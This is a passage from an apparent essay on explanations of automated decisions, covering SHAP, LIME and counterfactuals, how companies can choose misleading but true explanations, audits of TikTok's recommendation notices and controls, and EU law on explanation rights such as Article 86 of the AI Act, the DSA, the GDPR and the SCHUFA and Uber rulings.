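A lawyer on the team then worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. Article 86, for instance, entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. On the team's reading, this explanation must be faithful, stable and brief but need not cover the whole rationale. A mandatory property counts fully towards a method's total, a preferable one counts three-quarters and a partly required one counts half. A method is also excluded if it explains something other than what the provision covers. LIME explains single cases, so it cannot be used for the technical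 documentation of a whole system.

SHAP scored highest under all three groups of provisions that Sovrano and colleagues examined. For Article 86, it scored 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors (0.68) and RuleSHAP (0.67). Adjusting the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking, but this test did not vary the underlying 1-to-5 scores, which are less certain. The researchers say that a high score indicates promise but does not prove compliance.

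SHAP's top marks also depend on the baseline. It gets a 5 for missing nothing that matters, but if the baseline is a viewer of similar videos, it gives no credit to the toy user's viewing history, even though the user would never have seen the video without that history. A company could therefore adopt the highest-ranked method and still keep viewing histories out of its explanations. Much of the opportunity to mislead people comes from settings such as the baseline, which the ranking doesn't compare.

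### Explanations from a party with something to lose

This room for choice is central to Bordt and colleagues' argument against post-hoc explanations. They accept that such explanations help in cooperative settings, such as debugging a model, where the engineer and the employer both want the most informative explanation. They object to relying on them in adversarial settings, such as a refused loan. Their argument has four premises.

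*Interests conflict.* A rejected applicant may use the explanation to show that the bank discriminated, so the bank gains from giving one that nobody can contest. An adviser who deals with the same client for years has a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation would later damage the client's trust. The bank usually lacks this reason, because most rejected applicants get one explanation and leave. The same is true of a marketplace that closes a seller's account.

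*Post-hoc explanations are ambiguous.* Bordt and colleagues argue, with support from experiments on standard datasets, that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for an output. They applied four explanation algorithms to one prediction about one person's income. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE attributed the largest share to capital gains. They also trained two different models to predict the progress of diabetes. The models' predictions matched 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient for whom the predictions matched. A tumour classifier that was right 96% of the time and one trained on random labels had SHAP explanations that were hard to tell apart.

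*The provider can pick the explanation that suits it without lying.* A platform that does not want to discuss its records of what people watch could compare the toy user with other viewers of similar videos, and its explanation would then attribute nothing to those records. In a harsher example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in the same job and a much smaller loan. The bank has also computed a shorter counterfactual, that she would have been approved if she were a man, but withholds it.

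A provider can also change the explanation by adjusting the model itself. LIME and SHAP both test combinations of inputs that may never occur among real users. Suppose nobody on the platform follows the creator without having watched similar videos. The company could then raise the score for that combination from 0.4 to 0.9 without altering anyone's feed. With a user who does neither as the baseline, the credit for watching similar videos would fall from 0.3 to 0.05, and the credit for following would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The counterfactual about viewing history would also disappear. Bordt and colleagues cite published attacks on LIME and SHAP that exploit this weakness.

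*Outsiders cannot detect the choice.* There is no correct explanation to compare with the one the provider gave. An examiner who can query the model can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's outputs, but Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women. With access to the source code, an examiner could find a badly implemented or rigged method, but could not determine which of several reasonable baselines the provider should have used.

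Explanations are harder to check for outsiders who cannot query the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers a regulator or a group of users who have only a collection of decisions and the explanations that came with them. They can check an explanation against the decisions in similar cases only if enough cases fall within the small region that the explanation covers. Yadav and colleagues consider this hopeless for individual customers. On a platform, users would have to find others with nearly the same history.

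The argument is strong where a company offers its own explanation as evidence that it behaved well, but weaker as a case for giving people no explanation. The four experiments show how far explanations can diverge, but they do not measure how often the divergence would matter to a real applicant. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence arises because the methods measure different things. The fourth premise applies better to selective explanations than to false ones. If a marketplace tells a seller that it closed the account over sign-ins from two countries, the seller can at least show that the sign-ins were legitimate, even if the marketplace chose that reason from several.

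### Explanations that advertisers pay for

A company may have reasons to pick a particular explanation even if it fears no lawsuit. Greene and colleagues, who published a later version of their analysis in 2025, ask what would happen if advertisers paid for explanations. In their scheme, an employer's software rejects a job applicant and computes a counterfactual, such as "learn Python". Advertisers bid in an automatic auction lasting at most a tenth of a second, and the applicant receives the explanation next to an advertisement for a Python course. Companies rarely give consumers such explanations now, but they might start if they earned money from them.

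The employer can choose what to auction. Greene and colleagues describe an applicant, Sally, whom the software would have accepted if she had learned Python, gained three more years of experience or taken an MBA at a top business school. Learning Python would be easiest for her. But if business schools pay more per click, the employer earns more by recommending the MBA, and that explanation is just as true as the one recommending Python.

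In 2023, researchers simulated a lender on the German credit data, assuming that advertisers would pay ten times the usual price for four of the inputs. Preferring explanations that mention those inputs raised advertising income by 110%. Adding an expensive but unnecessary input to each explanation, which the researchers call a "spam explanation", raised it by 151%. Rejecting more applicants, which created more rejections to explain, raised it by 229%, though this figure leaves out the lost lending income. Spam explanations and extra rejections together raised it about tenfold.

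The percentages depend heavily on the assumed prices, and the starting sum was only about $4.5 million a year for all credit-card applications in the United States, so a card company is unlikely to redesign its lending for that amount. The simulation still shows that money can bias explanations without making them false. A faithfulness check would miss most of this bias. It would pass the explanation involving Sally's MBA, and usually the spam explanations too, because adding an unnecessary change to a counterfactual seldom stops it from working.

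### Limiting the provider's choice

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is to make the company fix its choices before it sees any case, which Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof to do. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment that binds it to one model and can also bind it to one set of explanation settings. For each decision, it then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof* that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the model. The company and the customer each contribute a random number to LIME's sampling step, so the company cannot keep drawing samples until it gets one it likes.

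In tests with small neural networks, a proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. That might be acceptable for a decision to close an account, though not for every post in a feed. The tests did not include any model as large as the transformer that ranks posts on X.

ExpProof prevents a company from swapping models or settings between cases, but it does not ensure that the initial choice is fair. A platform could commit to comparing every user with viewers of similar videos. Its explanations would then attribute none of the result to viewing history for anyone who had watched those videos, and each would still carry a valid proof. Before committing, the platform could also adjust the model's scores for combinations of inputs that never occur.

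Someone other than the company could choose the method and the baseline. No choice is uniquely right, as Bordt and colleagues would object, but law often settles such matters by convention. Accounting rules set how companies spread the cost of a machine over several years, although more than one way is reasonable, so that each company can't pick whichever makes its profits look best. A regulator could similarly require every lender to use the same reference group. If the person affected knows what comparison they want, the company could let them choose it. Under either rule, a company could still shape the model to produce convenient explanations.

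Companies also have fair reasons to limit how much they explain. Martens and colleagues warn that competitors may be able to reconstruct a model from enough explanations, and that telling customers why a card company flagged a payment teaches fraudsters to avoid round amounts. A zero-knowledge proof does not prevent either problem, because it cannot hide what the explanations themselves reveal.

The most drastic response is to require readable models. Bordt and colleagues say that if society will not leave operators of opaque models any discretion, it has to forbid such models where that discretion matters. If the toy platform had to publish its formula, it could not hide the role of viewing history behind a baseline, because anyone could see the term 0.4AB. But its engineers would still choose the inputs and training data, and a readable credit model that omits gender might include something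 closely correlated with it. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against a provider with something to hide.

A readable model is a realistic demand for an account risk score with a dozen inputs, but much less so for a feed like X's, which relies on learned parameters. If a regulator allows such a feed, Bordt and colleagues advise testing its decisions rather than studying the company's explanations of them.

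## Explaining a feed to its users

Testing a feed's decisions takes many accounts and several weeks. Most users have one account, so when an unexpected video appears, they can only look for a reason on the screen. Suppose someone who has never searched for diets is shown a video about rapid weight loss. They may want to understand why the platform showed it, predict whether watching to the end will bring more, or simply stop such videos from appearing. An accurate explanation of the cause could still leave them unable to predict or change what they see, and a button that stops the videos could work without revealing why they appeared.

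For *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 people who spend at least two hours a day on Facebook. Participants mostly wanted an explanation when Facebook recommended something unfamiliar, and also wanted to know how it used their personal data. They asked for short, non-technical explanations and some control so they could correct the recommendations. Most had never seen such an explanation and had to imagine one, so the interviews are better evidence of what people would ask for than of what would help them.

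### What EU law requires of a feed

Article 27 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Platforms must explain why the system suggests certain information, giving at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between several ways of ordering a feed, the platform must let them switch at any time from where the feed appears in the interface.

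The article requires a platform to explain its system as a whole. It does not require the platform to tell users why they saw a particular post, and it does not mention numerical weights. X might largely meet this duty with a sentence such as "We count a likely reply for more than a likely like because we value conversation." That sentence would have remained true even after X cut the weight of a reply.

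Article 27 also lets platforms offer no choice at all, but Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer an option that is not based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. This option is roughly a version without personalisation, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025). The usual example is a feed in chronological order.

In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) examined the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and found that the companies were converging on minimal compliance. Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that early audits also found large gaps between the criteria that platforms document and what outsiders can observe.

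The first court ruling on these articles came from the Netherlands, where the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. Facebook and Instagram let people choose a feed without profiling, but switched them back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Article 27 does not say that a choice has to last, but in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court held that it must. The court reasoned that a user who moves from the home page to the video section has not decided to undo their choice, and that having to repeat it leads to "choice fatigue". It also found the control for switching feeds too hard to reach on Facebook's home page, although Meta's auditors, quoted in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), called it "directly and easily accessible".

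Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them in about three, though around 4% of users had to wait longer. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had dropped all but its procedural objections, so the appeal did little to test the lower court's reading of Article 27. The order covers only Dutch users, and Fabbri notes that the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has not published its own interpretation.

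The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has been more specific. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, ask platforms to present the options equally, not to nudge users towards the profiled one, and to honour users' choices. A bright button for the personalised feed beside a small grey link for the other would presumably fail. The EDPB had adopted a draft three weeks before the Dutch ruling, but the summary of that draft (EDPB, 2025) did not include the request to honour users' choices.

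The Board also wants platforms to stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while the non-profiling option is on. Otherwise, a user who switched back after a month would find that the platform had kept updating their profile. Meta objected during the consultation that this expectation was "novel and unsupported" and that the demand for equal presentation overreached. The Board kept both provisions, but its guidelines only interpret the law, and a court could still side with Meta.

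### False reasons

Platforms explain some individual posts, usually through a menu item labelled "Why am I seeing this?" In December 2022, TikTok announced that it would make its recommendations more transparent (Waite, 2022, *Is demystifying the algorithm the key to safer social media?*). TikTok's notices list reasons such as "You commented on similar videos" or "This video is popular in your country."

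*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) checked whether these reasons were true. The researchers set up sock puppets, which are automated accounts posing as users, and collected the videos TikTok recommended to them along with any explanations. Some accounts did not engage with videos at all, while others liked, shared or followed. Because the researchers controlled the accounts, they could compare what each one had done with the reasons TikTok gave. TikTok showed the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of all the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment.

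This explanation is false whichever baseline TikTok chooses, although the choice of baseline can let a company pick among several true explanations. An account that has never commented has not commented on similar videos, however loosely TikTok defines "similar". The audit does not show how the error arose. TikTok may have recommended each video for an ordinary reason and attached the wrong explanation. But a user who stopped commenting to change their feed would have been acting on an explanation with no basis in what they had done.

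The 34% is the share of one account's videos that came with one particular false reason, so it does not show how often TikTok misinforms real users. For people who comment a lot, the same reason might be true, or they might have no way of knowing that it was false. The audit caught the error because the reason cited an action that the account had clearly never taken, whereas a reason like "You watched similar videos" would be much harder to disprove.

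It is unclear whether TikTok has since corrected the notices, as no later audit appears to have repeated the test. The feed itself has changed. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues reran older experiments on what drives the recommendations for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) and found that many of the earlier results no longer held. Watching a video now had the strongest influence, especially for longer or more than once, whereas a 2022 study had found that following an account mattered most. They did not check the notices. The figure from Mousavi and colleagues therefore shows that TikTok repeatedly gave a test account a false reason, but it does not show whether TikTok still does so.

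### Reasons that are true of almost everyone

Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. These reasons may well be true, but popularity cannot explain why one video appeared instead of another, because many videos are popular in any country and the user sees only a few of them.

Even reasons that mention the user's own behaviour can be too vague. A reporter for dot.LA, a technology news site, asked TikTok why it had recommended a video and learned only that it was popular in the country and "you shared similar videos". The reporter often sent recipes to friends, so the similarity might have been the food, but it might also have been a Christmas song in the soundtrack or the number of likes. Each possibility implies a different way of changing the feed, and the reporter could not tell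 from the notice which one was right.

Platforms give no reason for many of their recommendations. In 2025, X explained advertisements but not posts or suggested accounts, and Instagram explained posts but not its short videos, according to *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025). The explanations they did give were static text, the same for every kind of user. More specific explanations are technically possible. For example, the program by Černý and colleagues finds counterfactuals in a user's history.

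Users do not seem to mind vague notices very much. *Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 participants read short made-up scenarios containing explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. They rated how clear, understandable and actionable the explanations were, how far they trusted them, and how satisfied and sceptical they felt. People who knew more about algorithms gave better ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Most participants found the explanations satisfactory, but many still doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms worked.

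Alam and colleagues conclude that better interface design is not enough and that users need to learn more about algorithms. Learning more may help users interpret a vague explanation, but it would not make the explanation more specific. The experiment also measured what participants thought of the explanations, not whether they understood them or whether the explanations were true. "You commented on similar videos" is clear, short and easy to act on, so people could rate it highly without being able to check whether it was true.

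### Reasons without a working control

Suppose TikTok gave the user who saw the weight-loss video a true and specific reason: "You watched six fitness videos to the end." The user would understand why the video appeared and could predict that watching more fitness videos would bring more like it. But to undo the effect of the six videos they already watched, they would need a control. The obvious one is TikTok's "Not interested" button, which users have long suspected does nothing.

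In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app and gave each one an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers then copied each account's feed-viewing history to fresh accounts by replaying its messages to TikTok's servers. Because the copies shared the same history, the researchers could use them to see what would have happened if the same user had behaved differently.

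In a first trial, some copies of a cooking account kept watching cooking videos, some skipped them within two seconds, and some marked each one "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The button therefore worked better than skipping, and it reduced cooking to a share not significantly different from that in a feed with no personalisation.

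Kaplan and colleagues then ran a longer experiment five times for each topic. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic, while others kept skipping or pressing the button. The researchers counted a relapse if the accounts that went back got significantly more videos on the topic than the others.

| Topic | Share of feed once TikTok had learned the interest | Share for an account without it | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after using the button | Relapses after skipping |
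|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), an article from the researchers' university, reported that unwanted topics may return within minutes once a user stops pressing the button. But the accounts that stopped pressing it in the experiment also started watching the topic again, and many users whose interest had revived would want the feed to respond. The topic's return matters more for someone who pressed the button because they watch betting videos against their better judgement. Their explicit request ought to outweigh a lapse. In most runs, the request did outweigh the renewed watching, although a test of this size could miss a small return of the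 topic.

The researchers followed each account for only another 200 videos, so how long the effect lasts beyond that is unknown. Their accounts also marked every video on the topic, which is more persistent than most people would be. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same results. Real users would also have to find the button, which appears only after a long press on the video or inside the "Share" menu.

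Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that does not work as promised is a "dark pattern" (an interface that misleads people) and violates the DSA. That charge looks hard to prove from these results, since the button usually worked as promised. The complaint that TikTok hides the button seems stronger.

The European Commission has since taken a harsher view, announcing in November 2026 a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including some about weight loss and mental health struggles. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission considers measures such as the "Not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often TikTok recommends harmful content. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences,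 stop relying on viewing time and make the controls easier to reach. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission decides.

The Commission and Kaplan and colleagues could both be right. A button can clear a topic from the feed of everyone who presses it diligently but still do little for users as a whole, if few of them find it or if those most at risk keep watching. The legal basis is consistent with this reading. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the finding rests on the DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks (Articles 34 and 35) rather than on the rights to information and choice (Articles 27 and 38).

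### Whether controls serve users better than explanations

Given how poor the notices are, platforms might do more for users by improving the controls. Fabbri argues that user control should be the basis for applying the DSA's rules on recommender systems, because it lets people redirect the influence that platforms have over them. Controls also require less knowledge, since someone can press "Not interested" without knowing what a recommender system is, whereas the participants who got the most from Alam and colleagues' explanations already knew about algorithms. There is also direct evidence that a control can change a feed, but Alam and colleagues asked whether explanations seemed actionable, not whether anybody had managed to act on one.

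For a user who only wants the weight-loss videos to stop, a good button is worth more than a good explanation.

Users cannot easily tell whether a control works, though. Feeds vary so much from day to day that Kaplan and colleagues needed cloned accounts to separate the effect of the button from chance, and users cannot see what their feed would have shown if they had not pressed it. A platform could help by reporting the result, for example that fitness videos fell from 38% of a user's feed to 5% in the week after they pressed the button. Such a report would itself be an explanation, and auditors could check it.

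Controls can also be too blunt. The option that Article 38 guarantees removes all profiling, so a user who wants fewer weight-loss videos also has to give up personalised recommendations for recipes and football. Bits of Freedom complained that choosing the chronological feed also moved users to a different interface that lacked some essential functions. To offer finer controls, a platform has to tell users what it has inferred about them, because they cannot correct an inferred interest they do not know about.

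Users also have questions unrelated to steering their feed. The people Haque and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how Facebook used their data, which they could not learn from a button. A button also would not show the user with the weight-loss video whether the platform had guessed that they had an eating disorder, or whether an advertiser had paid for the placement.

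## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A driver whose account a ride-hailing company has suspended earns nothing there until the company lifts the suspension, whereas someone who dislikes a video can scroll past it. The driver may accept that the company has to look for fraud, but they need an explanation that lets them show the company has made a mistake about them.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish *contestability* from *recourse*, which most research on counterfactuals has tried to provide. Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time, such as paying off a debt before applying for another loan. It assumes that the first decision was right. Contestability means having information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be reconsidered. An explanation that serves one purpose often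 fails the other, because recourse requires facts that people can change, such as their income, while the most useful facts for a challenge are often ones they cannot change. For example, telling a rejected job applicant that he would have got an interview had he been white gives him no useful advice, but it does give him a strong ground for complaint.

Huang and Grote also distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review and evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They ask only that an explanation help people meet the lower standard.

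### Two notices to a suspended driver

Suppose a fraud model suspends a driver, and the company sends this notice:

> Our automated system has suspended your account because it detected trips that suggest fraud. You can appeal in the app.

This is about the least a company could write and still inform the driver, who learns what happened, that software did it and what the company suspects. But an honest driver and a dishonest one could only send the same appeal, which is that they did nothing wrong. The weakest notice that permits a real challenge would have to be more like this:

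> Our automated system suspended your account on 3 March for suspected fraud. On three trips (1 March at 14:10 and 18:45, 2 March at 09:20), your phone was far from the route while the fare was running. If even one of these trips had been normal, we would not have suspended you. We attach the location records. You can send us any evidence that the records are wrong or that you had a good reason. A member of staff who can lift the suspension will read it.

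Because the notice gives the dates, the driver knows what evidence to look for, such as proof that a road was closed at 18:45 on 1 March. They also know from the notice that clearing up one trip is enough. The evidence only matters because a reviewer has the power to lift the suspension. The notice does not describe the model, its weights or the distance at which it flags a trip, so it gives little help to competitors or fraudsters.

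| What really happened | What the driver can do with the short notice | What the driver can do with the detailed notice |
|---|---|---|
| A closed road forced a detour | Deny fraud in general terms | Send proof of the closure |
| The phone recorded the wrong location | Deny fraud in general terms | Compare the records with a dashcam or fuel receipt |
| Someone else was using the account | Deny fraud in general terms | Show that they were elsewhere at those times |
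| The model suspends innocent drivers more often in one district | Nothing | Nothing, without data on other drivers |

Suspensions over low ratings are harder to explain in this way. The company could list the dates and scores of the bad reviews without naming the passengers, but the driver could seldom prove that a one-star review was malicious.

### The DSA's statement of reasons

Article 17 of the DSA applies when a platform removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The platform must send the user a *statement of reasons* giving the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and why, any use of automation, and how to seek redress. The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible so that the user can use those remedies effectively. As written, this requirement comes close to the detailed notice. But the article covers restrictions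 on what users post or provide, so it may not help a driver whose passengers gave low ratings.

All online platforms except small ones also send each statement, with personal data removed, to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), examined 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms only partly followed its structure, and many entries were inconsistent, most of all those from X. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), studied 156 million statements and found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Most decisions relied on automation, although X reported using none.

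Both studies cover only the database's early months. They show that the database is useful for comparing platforms and spotting implausible reports, but it cannot be used to judge whether the platforms' reasons were good, because the entries leave out the posts. For example, a reader cannot tell whether a post that a platform removed as hate speech contained any.

### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

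The GDPR protects people affected by automated decisions mainly through two articles. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person can generally contest the outcome, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision, since the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage with no binding force of its own.

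In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how a company must explain an automated decision to the person it affects. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), neither would a formula that the person cannot use.

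Because the legal test includes the word "actually", an explanation must be faithful to pass. A reason like the one TikTok gave an account that had never commented would fail, however clearly it was worded.

The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. According to its press release, the explanation must "enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision". But even an accurate counterfactual may not meet that aim, because a company can choose among many and leave out the one that reveals discrimination.

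Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the Court ruled that a company cannot refuse an explanation outright on this ground. A national law that always puts trade secrets first breaches the GDPR. The company must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. However, few people would go through such proceedings over ten euros a month.

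### SCHUFA's secret weights

Credit scoring raises a further problem, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the customer. German banks that turned people down used to point to the score, while the credit bureau SCHUFA said that the bank had decided. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

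On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in the cases of four people who had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter with their stored data, the scores it had passed to other companies over the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The letters did not specify how much each type of data counted towards a score (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). A higher court in Dresden ruled largely in the claimants' favour in 2025. The Federal Court set those rulings aside, and the Dresden court must now hear all four cases again (ntv, 2026, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*).

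SCHUFA won its appeals, but under the written reasons, future applicants will get much of what the claimants wanted. Rijo reports that when a score was the decisive factor in a refusal, SCHUFA must tell the customer how it rated each type of data and how much each rating counted. It cannot withhold this information merely by calling its method a business secret. According to the regional court judgment LG Bayreuth (2025), German courts had treated the algorithms and weights as trade secrets since a Federal Court ruling in 2014. SCHUFA disclosed only generalities, such as that defaults and frequent moves lower a score.

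The Federal Court also made it easier for applicants to prove that a score was decisive, which had been hard because they cannot see a bank's internal files. If SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank refuses the customer shortly afterwards, a court can now presume that the score was the reason. The judges named six appeal courts that had required too much proof from consumers.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), welcomes this presumption but objects that the right to a deeper explanation begins only after someone has suffered a concrete disadvantage. A person who wants to know, before applying for a flat, how SCHUFA weighs their data has no such right. The judges even doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers to see.

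This restriction matters less to someone whose record contains a mistake than to someone whose record is correct but who thinks the method is unfair, for example because it penalises people who move often. SCHUFA's letters already listed the stored data, so the first person can look for the mistake before applying. The second has to be refused a flat or a loan before they can find out how much their moves counted.

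Even then, the weights may not show whether the outcome would have been different. For example, someone who finds a stranger's unpaid bill in their file needs to know what their score would have been without it.

Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing its old score with one based on twelve criteria, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. Hubrig argues that the judgments still matter because they interpret the GDPR, which also covers other companies' scores.

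### What the Netherlands fined Uber for

The largest penalty in this area is a fine against Uber for automated decisions about its drivers. The Dutch data protection authority has fined the company €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from October 2026. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

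The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and had not given drivers all the information about its automated decision-making that Article 13 requires when a company collects personal data. Neither finding is about the wording of a particular suspension notice. Even if Uber had sent every driver the detailed notice, it would still have let software cut off their income without a human decision. Uber has ended these practices but appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

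A human reviewer would not help much if they saw only a fraud score of 0.83 and clicked "confirm". The reviewer needs the dates, trips and location records as much as the driver does.

### The newest rights

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including some that employers use to manage workers. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even when a human makes the decision, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the software's output. But the short notice to the driver might be enough to meet the duty, since the notice states the software's role and the suspicion of fraud. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) also criticises Article 86 as structurally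 weak on enforcement and accountability.

The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026) therefore concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that it does not cover consumer credit scoring, although the Act treats such scoring as high-risk. Consumers must instead rely on Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. It entitles them to human intervention, a review and a comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment. It is also easier to invoke than the GDPR because the assessment need only involve automated processing, not rely on it alone.

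The start date of Article 86 is less certain. After the delays the EU agreed in 2026, organisations that use high-risk systems must begin assessing the effects on fundamental rights on 2 December 2027, as Rijo reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from that duty, so the delay may not formally apply to it. Someone refused a job today would still be unwise to count on Article 86 before that date.

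Drivers may gain more from the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It provides for human oversight, explanation and review of automated decisions about platform workers. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that it also covers restrictions on who is offered work. Such restrictions are harder to challenge than a suspension, because a worker may slip down the rankings over months without any one decision to dispute. A reviewer would need dated records of the worker's ranking and of the jobs available at the time, which would help distinguish a change in the software from a fall in demand.

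Workers who legally count as business users of the platform do not have the directive's right to a review. A separate EU regulation entitles them to a complaints procedure and information about ranking, so two people doing similar work can have different rights.

### Two American comparisons

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Its Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes mainly as a ban on discrimination, also entitles applicants to the specific main reasons for a refusal. Under its implementing rules, a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders have the same duty whether a person or a program made the decision, so American applicants avoid the dispute over whether a score was decisive. But applicants cannot tell from the main reasons how close they came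 to approval. The Act also covers only credit, so it would not help a suspended driver.

American courts have been more tolerant of secrecy. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a criminal case that Górski discusses, the sentencing court had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed the program's method to stay secret because the sentence had a separate rationale. In a dispute under the GDPR, the company would at least have to disclose its method to a court or an authority.

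### Lawful explanations that leave people no wiser

Górski argues that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with their duties but the customer learns nothing useful. Górski cites experiments in which researchers showed people legal texts and highlighted the passages that most influenced a model. The participants, who were used to facts and arguments, were unsure what to make of the highlighting. A table of Shapley values from a bank would probably confuse customers in a similar way.

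Górski wants companies to add a justification that gives the relevant facts, the rules and an argument connecting them. Judges are likewise expected to give reasons for a judgment, not to describe their brain activity. But a justification alone can hide the real cause, as with the classifier that reacted to a slang word. If the fraud model had actually reacted to a bank account that the driver shares with a relative, the driver could spend weeks explaining the three detours for nothing. Górski's proposal could avoid this because it would interpret the right to explanation as covering both the technical explanation and the justification.

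*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) raises a more basic objection by proving that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors cannot, by themselves, show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This absurd-looking result may well mean that the model is wrong about someone with similar data. But most models make mistakes somewhere, and the decision to refuse this applicant could still be correct.

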